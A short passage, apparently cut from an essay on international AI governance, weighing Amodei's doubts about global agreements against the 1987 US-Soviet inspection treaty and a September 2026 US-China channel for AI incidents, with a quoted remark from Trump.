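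Neither reply works well between countries. Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely and thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. However, the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites under a 1987 treaty. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump was reluctant to go further and gave reporters his reason: "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"
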